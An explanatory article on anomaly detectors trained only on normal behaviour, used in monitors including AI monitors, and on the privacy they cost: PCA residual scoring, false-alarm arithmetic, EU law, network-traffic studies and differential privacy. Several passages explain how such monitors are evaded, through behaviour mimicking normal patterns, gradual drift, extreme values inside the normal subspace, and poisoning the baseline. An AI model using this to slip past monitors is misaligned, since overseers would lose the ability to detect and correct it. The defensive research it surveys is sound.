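# Anomaly detectors trained on normal behaviour, and privacy-preserving oversight of AI monitors

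## What a detector trained on normal behaviour does, and whose data it exposes

Anomaly detection is a branch of statistics and machine learning that finds observations that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, engineers to find failing machines, and network administrators to find intruders. A normal-only detector is an anomaly detector trained only on examples of normal behaviour. It flags any departure from the normal pattern, whatever the cause.

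Such a detector is usually part of a monitor, an automated system that watches people, software or another AI system and raises alerts. An overseer is the person who receives the alerts and decides what to do about them. Most of what passes through a monitor comes from people who have done nothing wrong, and they lose privacy whenever an overseer reads their traffic, watches their video or opens their conversations. Detectors trained only on normal behaviour seem to reduce this loss, because they turn each observation into a single numerical score that an overseer might act on without looking at the underlying data. Whether this works depends partly on the mathematics of the score, but more on how often the detector is wrong and what happens after it raises an alert.

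### Why train on normal data alone

The familiar alternative is a classifier trained on labelled examples of known harms and harmless behaviour, which learns a boundary between them. Bacher, Ben-Gal and Shmueli (2021), in *A Non-Parametric Subspace Analysis Approach with Application to Anomaly Detection Ensembles*, sort detectors by the data they need. Supervised detectors need labels for both classes. Semi-supervised detectors use a few labels and a large unlabelled pool. Unsupervised detectors use no labels and rely on anomalies being much rarer than normal cases; where that assumption fails, they tend to raise many false alarms. One-class detectors, as normal-only detectors are usually called, need only normal examples, so they apply more widely than supervised ones.

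Often the only examples available are of normal behaviour. An operator may have years of sensor readings from a healthy turbine but none from the failure its engineers fear. Even where harms have occurred, they may vary so much that past examples are little help in recognising the next one. Deliberate misuse makes this worse. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that malicious users have an incentive to try novel strategies, because defenders can identify and prevent familiar ones far more easily. A classifier may label a new kind of attack harmless because no similar training example was labelled harmful. A detector trained only on normal data flags anything outside the boundary it has learned around that data, including attacks nobody has seen before.

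The drawback is that these detectors find unusual behaviour, which is not the same as harmful behaviour. Onnes (2022) argues in *Monitoring AI systems* that a model of normal data only describes the process that produced the data, so people have to supply separately any rule about how a system ought to behave. Her example is a system that decides on loans. The record of past decisions need not show what counts as a fair decision, so a detector fitted to that record cannot pick out the unfair ones. She also notes that the more possible cases there are, the smaller the probability of each, so a low probability alone does not make a case an outlier. Almost any long sentence, for example, has never been written before, but most such sentences are unremarkable.

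Detectors also make the opposite error, missing harmful behaviour that looks normal. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, says anomaly detection can miss attacks that mimic normal patterns and attacks that shift behaviour gradually enough to stay under the threshold. Detectors can even miss inputs that a person would find obviously odd. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that anomaly detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag random noise.

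### The normal subspace and two ways of scoring

Detectors differ in how they represent "normal". *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) groups recent methods into generative models, one-class classification and reconstruction. A generative model estimates how probable an observation is. One-class classification fits a boundary around the normal data. A reconstruction method compresses an observation into a form that suits normal data, rebuilds it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. The subspace detector is the simplest reconstruction method, and its mathematics can be written on one page.

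Suppose each observation is a vector x of d measurements. The builder computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of a collection of normal observations. Σ records how the measurements vary together. Principal component analysis finds d perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …, ordered from largest to smallest by λᵢ, the variance of the data along vᵢ. When measurements rise and fall together, as they often do, a few directions account for nearly all the variation. The builder keeps the first k directions as the columns of a matrix P, and these span the normal subspace, also called an eigenspace.

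Every new observation splits into a part inside the normal subspace, PPᵀ(x − μ), and a remainder outside it, which is the residual. The anomaly score is the squared length of the residual:

s(x) = ||(I − PPᵀ)(x − μ)||²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance is a different measure. It is the distance from the normal mean, with each direction scaled by how much normal data vary along it:

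D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If zᵢ is the coordinate of x − μ along vᵢ, the residual score is the sum of zᵢ² over the discarded directions only, while the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of zᵢ²/λᵢ over all directions. Movement within the normal subspace, however large, therefore adds nothing to the residual score.

For example, suppose a detector uses an office worker's daily logins and daily file accesses, each counted from its average. The two rise and fall together, with a variance of 25 along the direction (1,1)/√2 and 1 perpendicular to it, and the normal subspace is the line along (1,1). A very busy day at (10,10) lies on that line, so its residual is 0. Its coordinate along the line is 20/√2, whose square is 200, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 200/25 = 8. A day at (3,−3), with somewhat more logins than usual and somewhat fewer file accesses, lies entirely in the perpendicular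 direction. Its coordinate there is 6/√2, whose square is 18, and since the variance in that direction is 1, both scores are 18.

| Observation | Squared distance from the mean | Residual score | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 200 | 0 | 8 |
| (3, −3) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| (20, 20) | 800 | 0 | 32 |

Each measurement has a variance of 13, so both values in (3,−3) are less than one standard deviation from average, and a rule that checked logins and file accesses separately would not flag the day. Both scores detect the unusual combination. The residual score, however, misses extreme values inside the normal subspace. Missing (10,10) may be acceptable. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 8, and if the data follow a bell curve, about 1.8% of normal days exceed that. At (20,20) the Mahalanobis distance would exceed any sensible threshold, but the residual is still 0.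 An employee who copies files at several times the usual rate, while logging in proportionately more often, would therefore raise no residual alert.

The residual is still useful because it needs only the mean and k directions. Mahalanobis distance divides by every variance, including the tiny ones, which are the hardest to estimate, and Σ⁻¹ does not exist when there are fewer observations than measurements. The residual also doesn't flag people merely for using a service heavily, which protects their privacy but weakens detection.

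Having many measurements can also hide a fault. Bacher and colleagues describe a machine in which one module fails and disturbs only a few of many sensors, so the fault shows up in a small group of measurements but not in the data as a whole. They call such groups "subspaces", which are different from the normal subspace of principal component analysis. Suppose the residual covers 500 independent directions, each with variance 1 and bell-shaped noise. A normal case then scores about 500, give or take 32, so a fault that adds 18 to the score is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. To find such faults, Bacher and colleagues search for groups of strongly related measurements, run a detector on each group and combine the results.

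### What a threshold costs in privacy

A score becomes an alert when it exceeds a threshold. Builders can set the threshold without any harmful examples by scoring a fresh batch of normal cases and picking the value that only, say, 1% of them exceed. That 1% is the false positive rate, the share of normal cases that the detector flags. Builders do need harmful cases to measure the detection rate, the share of harmful cases that the detector catches, so they can deploy a normal-only detector without knowing its detection rate.

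A detector can expose many innocent people's data even when its false positive and detection rates are both known and look good. Suppose a service has 10 million interactions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its detector has a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate. The detector flags 9 of the harmful interactions and about 100,000 innocent ones, so roughly one alert in 11,000 is genuine. An overseer who spent one minute on each alert would need about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts, to review one day's alerts, and almost all of that time would go to reading the interactions of people who did nothing harmful. Just to make false alerts as few as genuine ones, the false positive rate would have to fall below one in a million with no loss of detection.

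Researchers often report a detector's quality as its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector in this example has a respectable AUROC of at least 0.89. But AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and does not depend on how rare harm is, so it is a poor guide to how many innocent people an overseer will look at. The false positive rate at the threshold in use is more informative.

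The Alan Turing Institute notes that sensitive thresholds produce too many false alarms, that conservative ones miss real anomalies, and that choosing between them takes knowledge of the particular domain. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors with high recall (their term for the detection rate) and few false alarms, since operators who get many false alarms suffer alarm fatigue. Fewer false alarms therefore help both privacy and safety, up to a point, because they mean fewer intrusions and overseers who still pay attention when a real alert arrives.

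### Four points of exposure

Personal data can leak through the training data, the fitted model, the alert, or the investigation that follows. A safeguard at one of these points generally doesn't protect the others.

The training data are the largest store of records. Someone has to gather records of ordinary behaviour, hold them while fitting the detector, and usually collect more when behaviour changes. The Alan Turing Institute warns that a reliable baseline requires substantial historical data and is harder to establish for systems with seasonal patterns or high natural variability. Anyone with access to these records, whether an engineer, a contractor or a thief, can read them without using the detector.

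The fitted model can still expose individuals, although it looks much safer because μ and P summarise many people. If an observer knows the mean μ of n records and then learns the new mean μ′ after one more person joins, they can recover that person's record exactly as x = (n + 1)μ′ − nμ. An attacker will rarely have this information, but the example shows that averaging doesn't guarantee privacy. A single extreme record can also tilt a principal direction towards itself. Some other detectors keep more than a summary, such as a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a new case by its distance from stored training examples and so keeps a copy of the data as its model.

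Even an alert with no content discloses that a particular account or person behaved unusually at a particular time, and an employer may draw conclusions from that alone. A bare score is also hard to act on. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that organisations running hazardous systems need candidate explanations of how an anomaly arose, and they suggest that detectors help locate its origin and sort nuisances from hazards. For a subspace detector, the natural explanation is the residual, which shows the measurements that failed to fit. In the office example, the residual of (3,−3) is the vector (3,−3), so the explanation discloses the complete record. With more measurements, the residual is only part of the observation, but it is the part in which that person differs from everyone else.

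When investigating an alert, the overseer opens the record that triggered it and very likely related records too, such as the account's earlier activity, footage of other people in the video, or the rest of a conversation. Human review of flagged chats is one example. The number of these investigations depends directly on the false positive rate, and they also expose people the detector never flagged.

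### Why normal-only training is not a privacy protection

A detector can expose sensitive data even if it has never processed an example of wrongdoing. Most of the sensitive material in these systems is the ordinary behaviour of innocent people, and a detector trained only on normal behaviour learns from nothing else. It may well need more of this material than a classifier does, because it has to cover every legitimate way of behaving, while a classifier can concentrate on the boundary with a known harm.

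Anomaly detection also makes it hard to limit the kinds of data collected. The builder of a classifier can drop measurements that do not help separate the two classes. Bacher and colleagues explain that this is usually impossible for anomaly detection, because a measurement that looks useless during training may be the one that reveals a future anomaly. A builder who accepts this argument has a reason to keep every measurement.

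The Turing Institute mentions false positives for legitimate edge cases and for behaviour that is rare but valid. A simple example shows how the detector's geometry produces them. Suppose one user in a thousand belongs to a group whose behaviour lies 10 units from everyone else's in some direction, perhaps because they write in a minority language or work at night. The group adds only about 0.1 to the variance in that direction, too little for principal component analysis to keep the direction as part of the normal subspace. Each member therefore has a residual score of about 100, and the detector treats them as anomalies even though their data was in the training set.

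A detector with a 1% false positive rate can therefore flag the same people day after day, rather than flagging everyone equally often. These people are also the easiest to identify after names are removed, since an unusual combination of habits may fit only one person in a building or a town. Because a detector trained only on normal behaviour selects for unusual behaviour, removing names gives less protection, on average, in the cases it passes to an overseer than in the cases it doesn't.

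### Differential privacy and privacy by design

Differential privacy guarantees that adding, removing or changing one record alters the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Formally, a randomised computation M satisfies it if Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of data sets D and D′ that differ in one record. The factor is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1. Designers usually achieve this by limiting how far one record can move a result, then adding random noise on that scale. The noise would prevent anyone from reliably recovering a record by subtracting one mean from another. The guarantee covers only what the computation releases, so it does not stop an engineer from reading the raw training data. Because it hides the influence of any single record, it also limits how well anyone can use the output to find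 a single outlier.

Privacy by design is the practice of building limits on the collection, use and visibility of personal data into a system from the start, rather than writing a policy for a system that already exposes everything. The idea circulated in software engineering before it became law. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (Bygrave, 2017) examines its legal form, Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which calls for core data protection principles to be part of the design and development of systems that process personal data. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a monitor, this could mean discarding faces before analysis or computing the score on a user's own device. Privacy by design has no set formula, and the GDPR gives little detail about which measures suffice, so two systems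 can both claim it while exposing very different amounts of data.

### The legal duties

EU law places conflicting demands on the builder of a monitor. Article 5 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. Under its principle of data minimisation, they may process only what is adequate, relevant and necessary for those purposes. Article 25, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 25 GDPR Data protection by design and by default*, makes this principle a design duty. Organisations must take suitable measures both when they decide how to process data and during the processing itself. The article gives pseudonymisation, the replacement of names by codes, as an example. Its second paragraph, which the Dresden consultancy DATUREX reprints, extends the duty to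 the amount of data collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and who can gain access. Keeping every measurement a detector takes in case it proves useful is hard to reconcile with these requirements.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act pulls the other way. It applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that can include software for evaluating employees' behaviour but would not usually include an ordinary network-intrusion detector. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to monitor such a system's operation, including to detect and address anomalies, and to interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. (Where only one alert in 11,000 is genuine, the likelier habit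 is to dismiss them all.)

The two laws do not contradict each other on a strict reading. Article 14 requires what is "appropriate and proportionate" and does not give overseers a right to see all the underlying data. But a score of 18 is hard to interpret on its own, and most ways of making it interpretable disclose something about the person whose behaviour produced it. A builder has to find the least disclosure that still lets an overseer judge whether the alert is sound, and neither law specifies how much that is.

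The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the duties in Article 14 of the AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

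The GDPR may change too. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position on amending it. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a proposed Article 25a would clarify when pseudonymised data count as personal. The same record could be personal data for the company that holds the key to the codes but not for an independent recipient with no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. That would matter for monitors that send coded alerts to outside overseers, though the easier a flagged person is to recognise from behaviour alone, the weaker the recipient's case that the data are not personal. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), dated 24 November, notes that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position.

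## Network traffic: measuring distance from the normal subspace

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot introduced the residual score to network monitoring in 2004, in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*. They adapted it from chemical engineers, who had used subspace methods to find faults in industrial processes. They used it to look for sudden jumps or drops in traffic volume on network backbones, the high-capacity cores that carry traffic between a network's main sites. A flooding attack, a misconfigured router or a change of route can cause such jumps or drops.

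In the paper, a flow is all the traffic that enters the backbone at one site and leaves at another, so it combines the activity of everyone sending data between those two sites. Recording every flow was too expensive for many internet providers, but most already counted the bytes crossing each link. A jump in one flow adds the same number of bytes to every link on its route. Other traffic usually hides the increase on any single link, so the subspace method looks for small increases that appear together across links.

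### From link loads to an alert

Lakhina and colleagues put a week of link loads into a matrix, with one row for each of the 1,008 ten-minute intervals and one column for each link. The matrix had 49 columns for Sprint-Europe, a commercial network with 13 sites, and 41 for Abilene, which connected American universities. They subtracted each column's mean so that differences in average load would not distort the result, then computed the principal components.

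Three or four components accounted for the vast majority of the variance. In one week of Sprint data, the first two followed the daily cycle of busy and quiet hours that most links share, while later ones, such as the sixth and eighth, showed isolated spikes. To choose the normal subspace, Lakhina and colleagues checked how far the week's traffic moved along each component in order. They stopped at the first component where it strayed more than three standard deviations from the mean, and kept the earlier ones. This rule kept four components in each of their three data sets, two weeks from Sprint and one from Abilene.

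Every interval then receives a residual score, and an alert follows if the score exceeds a threshold δ². Lakhina and colleagues took the threshold from a 1979 result by the statisticians Jackson and Mudholkar:

δ² = φ₁ [1 + c√(2φ₂h₀²)/φ₁ + φ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/φ₁²]^(1/h₀), with h₀ = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃/(3φ₂²)

Here φ₁ is the sum of the variances along the discarded directions, φ₂ is the sum of their squares, and φ₃ is the sum of their cubes. The constant c sets the false positive rate, and is 3.09 for a rate of 0.1%. If there were 45 discarded directions, each with variance 1, an ordinary interval would score about 45 and the threshold would be about 80. The formula assumes that the data follow a bell curve, which Lakhina and colleagues did not check closely.

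An alert gives only the time of an anomaly, so the method then tests every flow to find the one responsible. For each flow, it uses the routing table to identify the links the flow crosses, calculates how much extra or missing traffic on those links would best explain the residual, and subtracts that amount. The flow that leaves the smallest residual is the likely source, and the amount subtracted for it gives the size of the anomaly in bytes.

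Lakhina and colleagues fitted the subspace to the same week of traffic that they then searched for anomalies, without removing the anomalies first, so the detector was not strictly trained on normal behaviour alone. The method relied on anomalies being too rare and too small to shape the leading components.

### What the detector caught

To check the alerts, Lakhina and colleagues reconstructed the flows from sampled packets (the small units in which networks carry data). They marked the largest spikes using Fourier analysis, which fits regular cycles to each flow and measures departures from them, and separately using exponential smoothing, which predicts each value from the recent past. The table gives the results with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

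| Data | Reference method | Anomalies detected | False alarms among normal intervals | Detected anomalies traced to the right flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, July | Fourier | 9 of 9 | 1 of 999 | 9 of 9 |
| Sprint, August | Fourier | 7 of 11 | 0 of 997 | 6 of 7 |
| Abilene, April | Fourier | 5 of 6 | 10 of 1,002 | 3 of 5 |
| Sprint, July | Smoothing | 4 of 5 | 6 of 1,003 | 4 of 4 |
| Sprint, August | Smoothing | 3 of 4 | 4 of 1,004 | 2 of 3 |
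| Abilene, April | Smoothing | 2 of 3 | 13 of 1,005 | 1 of 2 |

The two halves of the table describe the same 32 alerts. Fourier analysis confirmed 21 of them and exponential smoothing only 9, so the share of genuine alerts was either about two thirds or just over a quarter, depending on the reference. On Abilene the false positive rate was 1.0% or 1.3%, at least ten times the intended value. Lakhina and colleagues inspected the false alarms and concluded that in most cases the reference methods had underestimated a real anomaly. They may well be right, but this means the low false positive rate depends partly on the judgement of the people who built the detector.

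They also inserted artificial spikes into every flow at every interval of a day. The detector caught 93% of the large spikes on Sprint and 90% on Abilene. It also flagged 15% of the smaller spikes on Sprint and 5% on Abilene, though they had chosen the size of these spikes to be too small to matter. A spike of a given size was easier to detect in a small flow than in a large one, because large flows vary more and the normal subspace tends to align with them.

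Even on the less favourable count, 32 alerts in three weeks is manageable for the operator, who is the overseer here. The detector scores the whole network once every ten minutes, or 1,008 times a week. If it scored each user separately at the same false positive rate, it would produce far more alerts, each about a particular person.

### What link volumes reveal

The detector's input is the number of bytes on each link, with no messages, web addresses or names. An alert adds a time, a pair of network sites and an estimated volume. On a busy backbone, this reveals almost nothing about any one user, because an evening of one person's video is a tiny share of the total traffic.

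However, this privacy protection comes from having many people share a link, not from the mathematics. If a link serves one small company, an observer can tell from byte counts when staff arrive and leave, and whether somebody sent out a large amount of data at three in the morning. On a home connection, the observer can tell when the household is awake. The detector is also more sensitive to changes in small flows, so a given amount of traffic is more likely to trigger an alert when it comes from a small group of users.

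Investigating an alert exposes more about users than the alert itself does. Lakhina and colleagues proposed that an alert could trigger temporary collection of detailed records at the routers concerned, including the traffic's source and destination addresses. This is a reasonable way to limit collection, since the operator gathers detailed records only after an alert. But the records cover everyone using those routers at the time, most of whom had nothing to do with the anomaly.

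Testing the detector was also intrusive. For Sprint, the researchers sampled every 250th packet and grouped the records by blocks of addresses. For Abilene, they sampled 1% of packets and used their addresses, port numbers (which indicate the type of service) and protocols. Abilene deleted the last 11 bits of each destination address, which made each address indistinguishable from 2,047 others. An operator who runs the detector on link volumes alone doesn't need this packet data, but has no independent way to measure how often the detector is wrong.

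The method's success created pressure to collect more data. *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2005), by the same researchers, moved from byte counts to the distributions of addresses and ports. It summarised each distribution by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of packets with the i-th address or port. Entropy is 2 bits when packets are split equally among four addresses and 0 when they all go to one. A rush of visitors to one website therefore lowers the entropy of destination addresses even when total volume barely changes. Using entropy made detection sensitive to a much wider range of anomalies. An entropy value reveals little by itself, but computing it, unlike counting bytes, requires the operator to process records of which addresses exchanged traffic.

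### How many components to keep

In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found that the method was much harder to use than the early results suggested. Diot, one of its inventors, was a co-author, and the group ran Lakhina's own software. They analysed the entropy of addresses and ports for one week of November 2005 on Abilene and on Geant, which linked the research networks of 30 European countries. They judged 3,553 detections from many different settings and classed 1,619 as false.

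Their percentages of false positives appear to be shares of alerts, not of normal intervals, so they can't be compared with the rates in the table above. But they vary a lot with the number of components. With Geant's traffic grouped by the router where it entered, the percentage ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as the number of components varied between two and six. With traffic grouped by incoming link, it rose from 9.2% to 31.6% when the number of components went from six to eight.

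No available rule reliably gave the right number of components. The three-sigma rule kept two for Geant's routers, where three worked best, and this tripled the percentage of false positives. It kept none for Abilene's routers, which leaves no normal subspace to measure distance from. Choosing enough components to reach a fixed share of the variance also failed. Abilene's incoming links needed at least 95 components to capture 90% of the variance, although the curve of variance per component levelled off after a few.

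The number of components therefore determines how many innocent people an investigation reaches, and an operator cannot set it properly without knowing which alerts are false. Ringberg and colleagues checked the alerts by hand, examining the ten most frequent source addresses, destination addresses and ports in the traffic for an hour and a half on either side of each one. An operator who tuned a detector the same way would read details of ordinary traffic before the detector had protected anyone's privacy.

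### Grouping, and the wrong suspect

How an operator groups traffic affects both its privacy and the quality of detection. Grouping by entry router gives the coarsest data. At the best setting, it produced the lowest percentage of false positives on both networks but also the fewest detections, because ordinary traffic hid all but the most obvious anomalies. Grouping by incoming link gave finer data and more detections, but on Abilene more than 40% of those alerts were false regardless of the number of components, largely because links with little traffic fluctuate a lot. Ringberg and colleagues counted anomalies on such small flows as false positives because they thought operators would not care about them, though some operators might.

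Grouping traffic into flows between pairs of sites offered the best balance on Abilene. On Geant, however, it produced 552 flows with four entropy values each, or 2,208 measurements. The method needs at least as many time intervals as measurements, which at 15 minutes per interval means 23 days of data. Finer measurement therefore requires keeping data for longer, and the principle of data minimisation is a reason to avoid both.

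Ringberg and colleagues also questioned whether alerts are attributed to the right flows. They tested a common heuristic that attributes each alert to the flows contributing most to the measurements at that time. On Geant it attributed 70% of all alerts to a single entry router, while 29% of Abilene's flows never received any. They did not expect an even spread, but they saw no reason why the largest contributors should be the cause. Some of the false positives in their study probably came from this step, since the detector may have found a real anomaly that the heuristic then attributed to the wrong flow. Even when the anomaly is real, a wrong attribution leads the operator to collect the records of people whose traffic passes through a router where it did not occur.

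Their study covered only events the detector had flagged, so they could not tell how many anomalies the detector missed.

A later paper, *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, attributed the sensitivity mainly to correlation over time, and also to changes in what is normal and the choice of components. Principal component analysis treats the intervals as separate observations, but traffic in one interval strongly resembles traffic in the one before. Allowing for this correlation improved detection considerably in the paper's test, which used several measurements from a single router instead of one measurement from many. A useful subspace detector therefore need not combine data from a whole network.

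### When the baseline contains anomalies

Because the 2004 method learned from whatever traffic it received, a large enough disturbance could become part of the normal subspace. Ringberg and colleagues found an example in an outage on Geant on 15 November 2005. The detector flagged fewer than 13% of the network's links, even though 75 of its 77 incoming links carried no packets. With traffic grouped by router, it made only eight detections in 18 hours, although at times only two of the 23 routers carried any traffic. The outage had added so much variance that one of the leading components described it, so it largely dropped out of the residual.

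They recommended removing large anomalies before fitting the subspace. But this requires another detector to find them, and that detector might miss medium-sized anomalies, which could still distort the baseline.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) measured how well the subspace method detected flooding attacks on Abilene after an adversary had contaminated, or poisoned, the training traffic. When trained on clean traffic, the detector missed 3.67% of the attacks. Contamination that raised average link traffic by 10% increased the miss rate to 28% when the adversary could observe only a small part of the network, and to 38% when the adversary knew the traffic on every link. Heavier contamination by the fully informed adversary pushed the miss rate above 90%, although that much extra traffic would probably attract attention.

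Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the parts of the method that a few extreme values can distort. Ordinary principal component analysis uses means and variances, whereas ANTIDOTE centres the data on a form of median and looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of values from their median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 39, but the median is 3 and the median absolute deviation is 1. In principle, the median absolute deviation tolerates corruption of up to half the data. ANTIDOTE also uses a threshold formula that better suits the residuals, which contained more extreme values than a bell curve would produce.

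*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account by four of the same researchers, reports that the robust version resists poisoning and has a significantly lower false positive rate than the original when both learn from poisoned data. The robust version also removed a weakness that the original had even when trained on clean data. Extra traffic on two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles barely increased the original's residual, so an attack there could go unnoticed.

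Robustness puts unusual but legitimate users at a disadvantage, because the calculation does not distinguish a minority's data from a poisoner's. Suppose a fifth of the normal data lies 10 units from the rest in some direction. This adds 16 to the variance in that direction, so ordinary principal component analysis would probably include the direction in the normal subspace. The median absolute deviation hardly changes, so the robust method may leave the direction out and flag the whole group. Someone has to decide which departures from the majority are legitimate, and may need to look at the people involved to do so.

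### Choosing dimensions by comparison

In *A New Approach to Dimensionality Reduction for Anomaly Detection in Data Traffic*, Huang, Sethu and Kandasamy (2016) examined how many components to keep. The usual method fixes the number in advance from normal traffic alone, for example by keeping enough components to capture 99% of the variance. Huang and colleagues argued that the best number depends on how current traffic differs from normal traffic, and so changes from one period to the next.

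Their method computes two covariance matrices, one for normal traffic and one for a recent window of time. It takes the first k principal components of each, as the columns of matrices A and B, and measures the angle θ between the two subspaces:

sin θ = ||(I − AAᵀ)B||

The original method applies the matrix I − AAᵀ to a single observation to get the residual, while this one applies it to the main directions of current traffic. An angle of 0° means that the two subspaces coincide, and 90° means that current traffic has a main direction perpendicular to the normal subspace. In the earlier office example, if logins began to rise whenever file accesses fell, the main direction would turn from (1,1) to (1,−1), and the angle would be 90° with k = 1. The algorithm looks for a k just large enough to bring the angle close to its maximum.

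This answers the complaint about a fixed number of components well, and in simulations on real traffic Huang and colleagues report advantages over the variance-based approach. But the angle can be misleading. If the fluctuations in every measurement doubled together, all the covariances would quadruple but the principal components would stay the same, so the angle would be zero. And if two directions have nearly equal variance, chance can swap their order and produce an angle of 90° although little has changed. An operator would still need a threshold for the angle, and probably a separate check on volume.

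The other objections mostly still apply. The method accepts any set of traffic measurements, so the operator must still decide how to group them. A large angle shows that the pattern of traffic has changed but doesn't identify which flow caused the change. Huang and colleagues say that attackers would find it much harder to imitate normal traffic, which is plausible because the comparison includes the current pattern. But if an attacker instead corrupted the record of normal traffic, the poisoned reference matrix would distort the angle just as a poisoned baseline distorts the residual.

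The version for distributed networks is more promising for privacy. Each node keeps its own measurements and exchanges intermediate results with its neighbours, so the nodes can estimate the angle together without sending all the raw data to a central station. This removes the need for a single database of everyone's traffic, which an overseer or a thief could search. However, Huang and colleagues designed it mainly to reduce communication, and they offer no guarantee about what a neighbour could infer from the messages.

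## Security logs analysed by outsiders: differential privacy against the outlier

Unlike the network operators in the previous section, many organisations send their security logs to an outside company for analysis. *DPOAD* (Mohammady, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons. Small devices lack the computing power to analyse their own data, specialists know more about attacks than most of their clients, and an outsider with many clients can spot the same malware in several places. But logs are sensitive. A typed command can contain a password or the name of a patient's file, so the organisation wants the analyst to find the anomalies without reading anything else.

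Replacing the names and addresses in security logs with codes gives only weak protection. *Novel Approaches to Preserving Utility in Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Mohammady, 2022) describes an attack on network records coded so that addresses that begin alike still begin alike. The attacker sends traffic with distinctive times and port numbers into the network, finds it again in the coded records, and learns the codes for a few addresses. The shared beginnings then reveal parts of many others. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the probability of an output, and this limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, but an anomaly detector is useful only if one record can change its output a great deal.

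### The error that differential privacy forces

Let D be a log with one anomalous record, and let D′ be the same log with that record changed to an ordinary one. The correct answer is "anomalous" for D and "normal" for D′. If the detector errs with probability at most β on each log, it answers "anomalous" with probability at least 1 − β on D and at most β on D′. Differential privacy lets these probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so:

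1 − β ≤ e^ε · β, and therefore β ≥ 1/(1 + e^ε)

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Smallest possible β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.7% |

Mohammady and colleagues credit this bound to *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019). The bound does not depend on the size of the log or the design of the detector, so more data or a better algorithm does not help.

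If the two error rates differ, the same argument shows that the detection rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate. A detector that catches 90% of harmful cases with a 1% false positive rate therefore needs an ε of at least 4.5. To catch 90% with a false positive rate of one in a million, which rare harms may require, ε would have to be at least 13.7. An output could then be 900,000 times more likely with a person's record than without it, so the guarantee would provide almost no privacy.

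The bound applies to anyone who sees the detector's answer, but an analyst can compute an answer without learning it. One method is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data whose result only the key holder can read. Kurt, Yılmaz and colleagues (2022), in *Online Privacy-Preserving Data-Driven Network Anomaly Detection*, warn that the heavy computation may limit its practical use. In Mohammady's approach, the analyst examines many versions of the records, only one of them real, and the owner secretly retrieves the report on the real one. The owner gets an exact answer, and the analyst doesn't know which report is true. However, in the variant that hides the real version perfectly, the fake versions still contain a lot of sensitive information.

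### When normal-only training avoids the bound

A normal-only detector can avoid the conflict because it learns from one set of records and scores another. Suppose an organisation fits a detector to last year's normal logs with differential privacy, then scores today's records. If last year's logs cover many people, changing one person's record in them hardly changes the detector and rarely changes the correct answer about a record from today. The privacy guarantee covers only last year's logs, so it does not limit how strongly the answer may depend on the record being scored.

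The differential privacy guarantee does not protect the people whose records the detector scores. Somebody needs those records in the clear to compute the scores. If the organisation does the scoring on its own machines, the outside analyst need not see the records. If the analyst does it, the organisation has to hand over every new record, and differential privacy has protected only the old ones.

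### Fitting the subspace privately

*Analyze Gauss* (Dwork, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) studies how to release a principal subspace with differential privacy. Let A be a centred matrix with one row per person and one column per measurement, and suppose that no row has length greater than 1. (The builder has to scale down any that do.) Then AᵀA is the covariance matrix multiplied by the number of people. Removing a person with record x changes AᵀA by xxᵀ, whose squared entries add up to at most 1.

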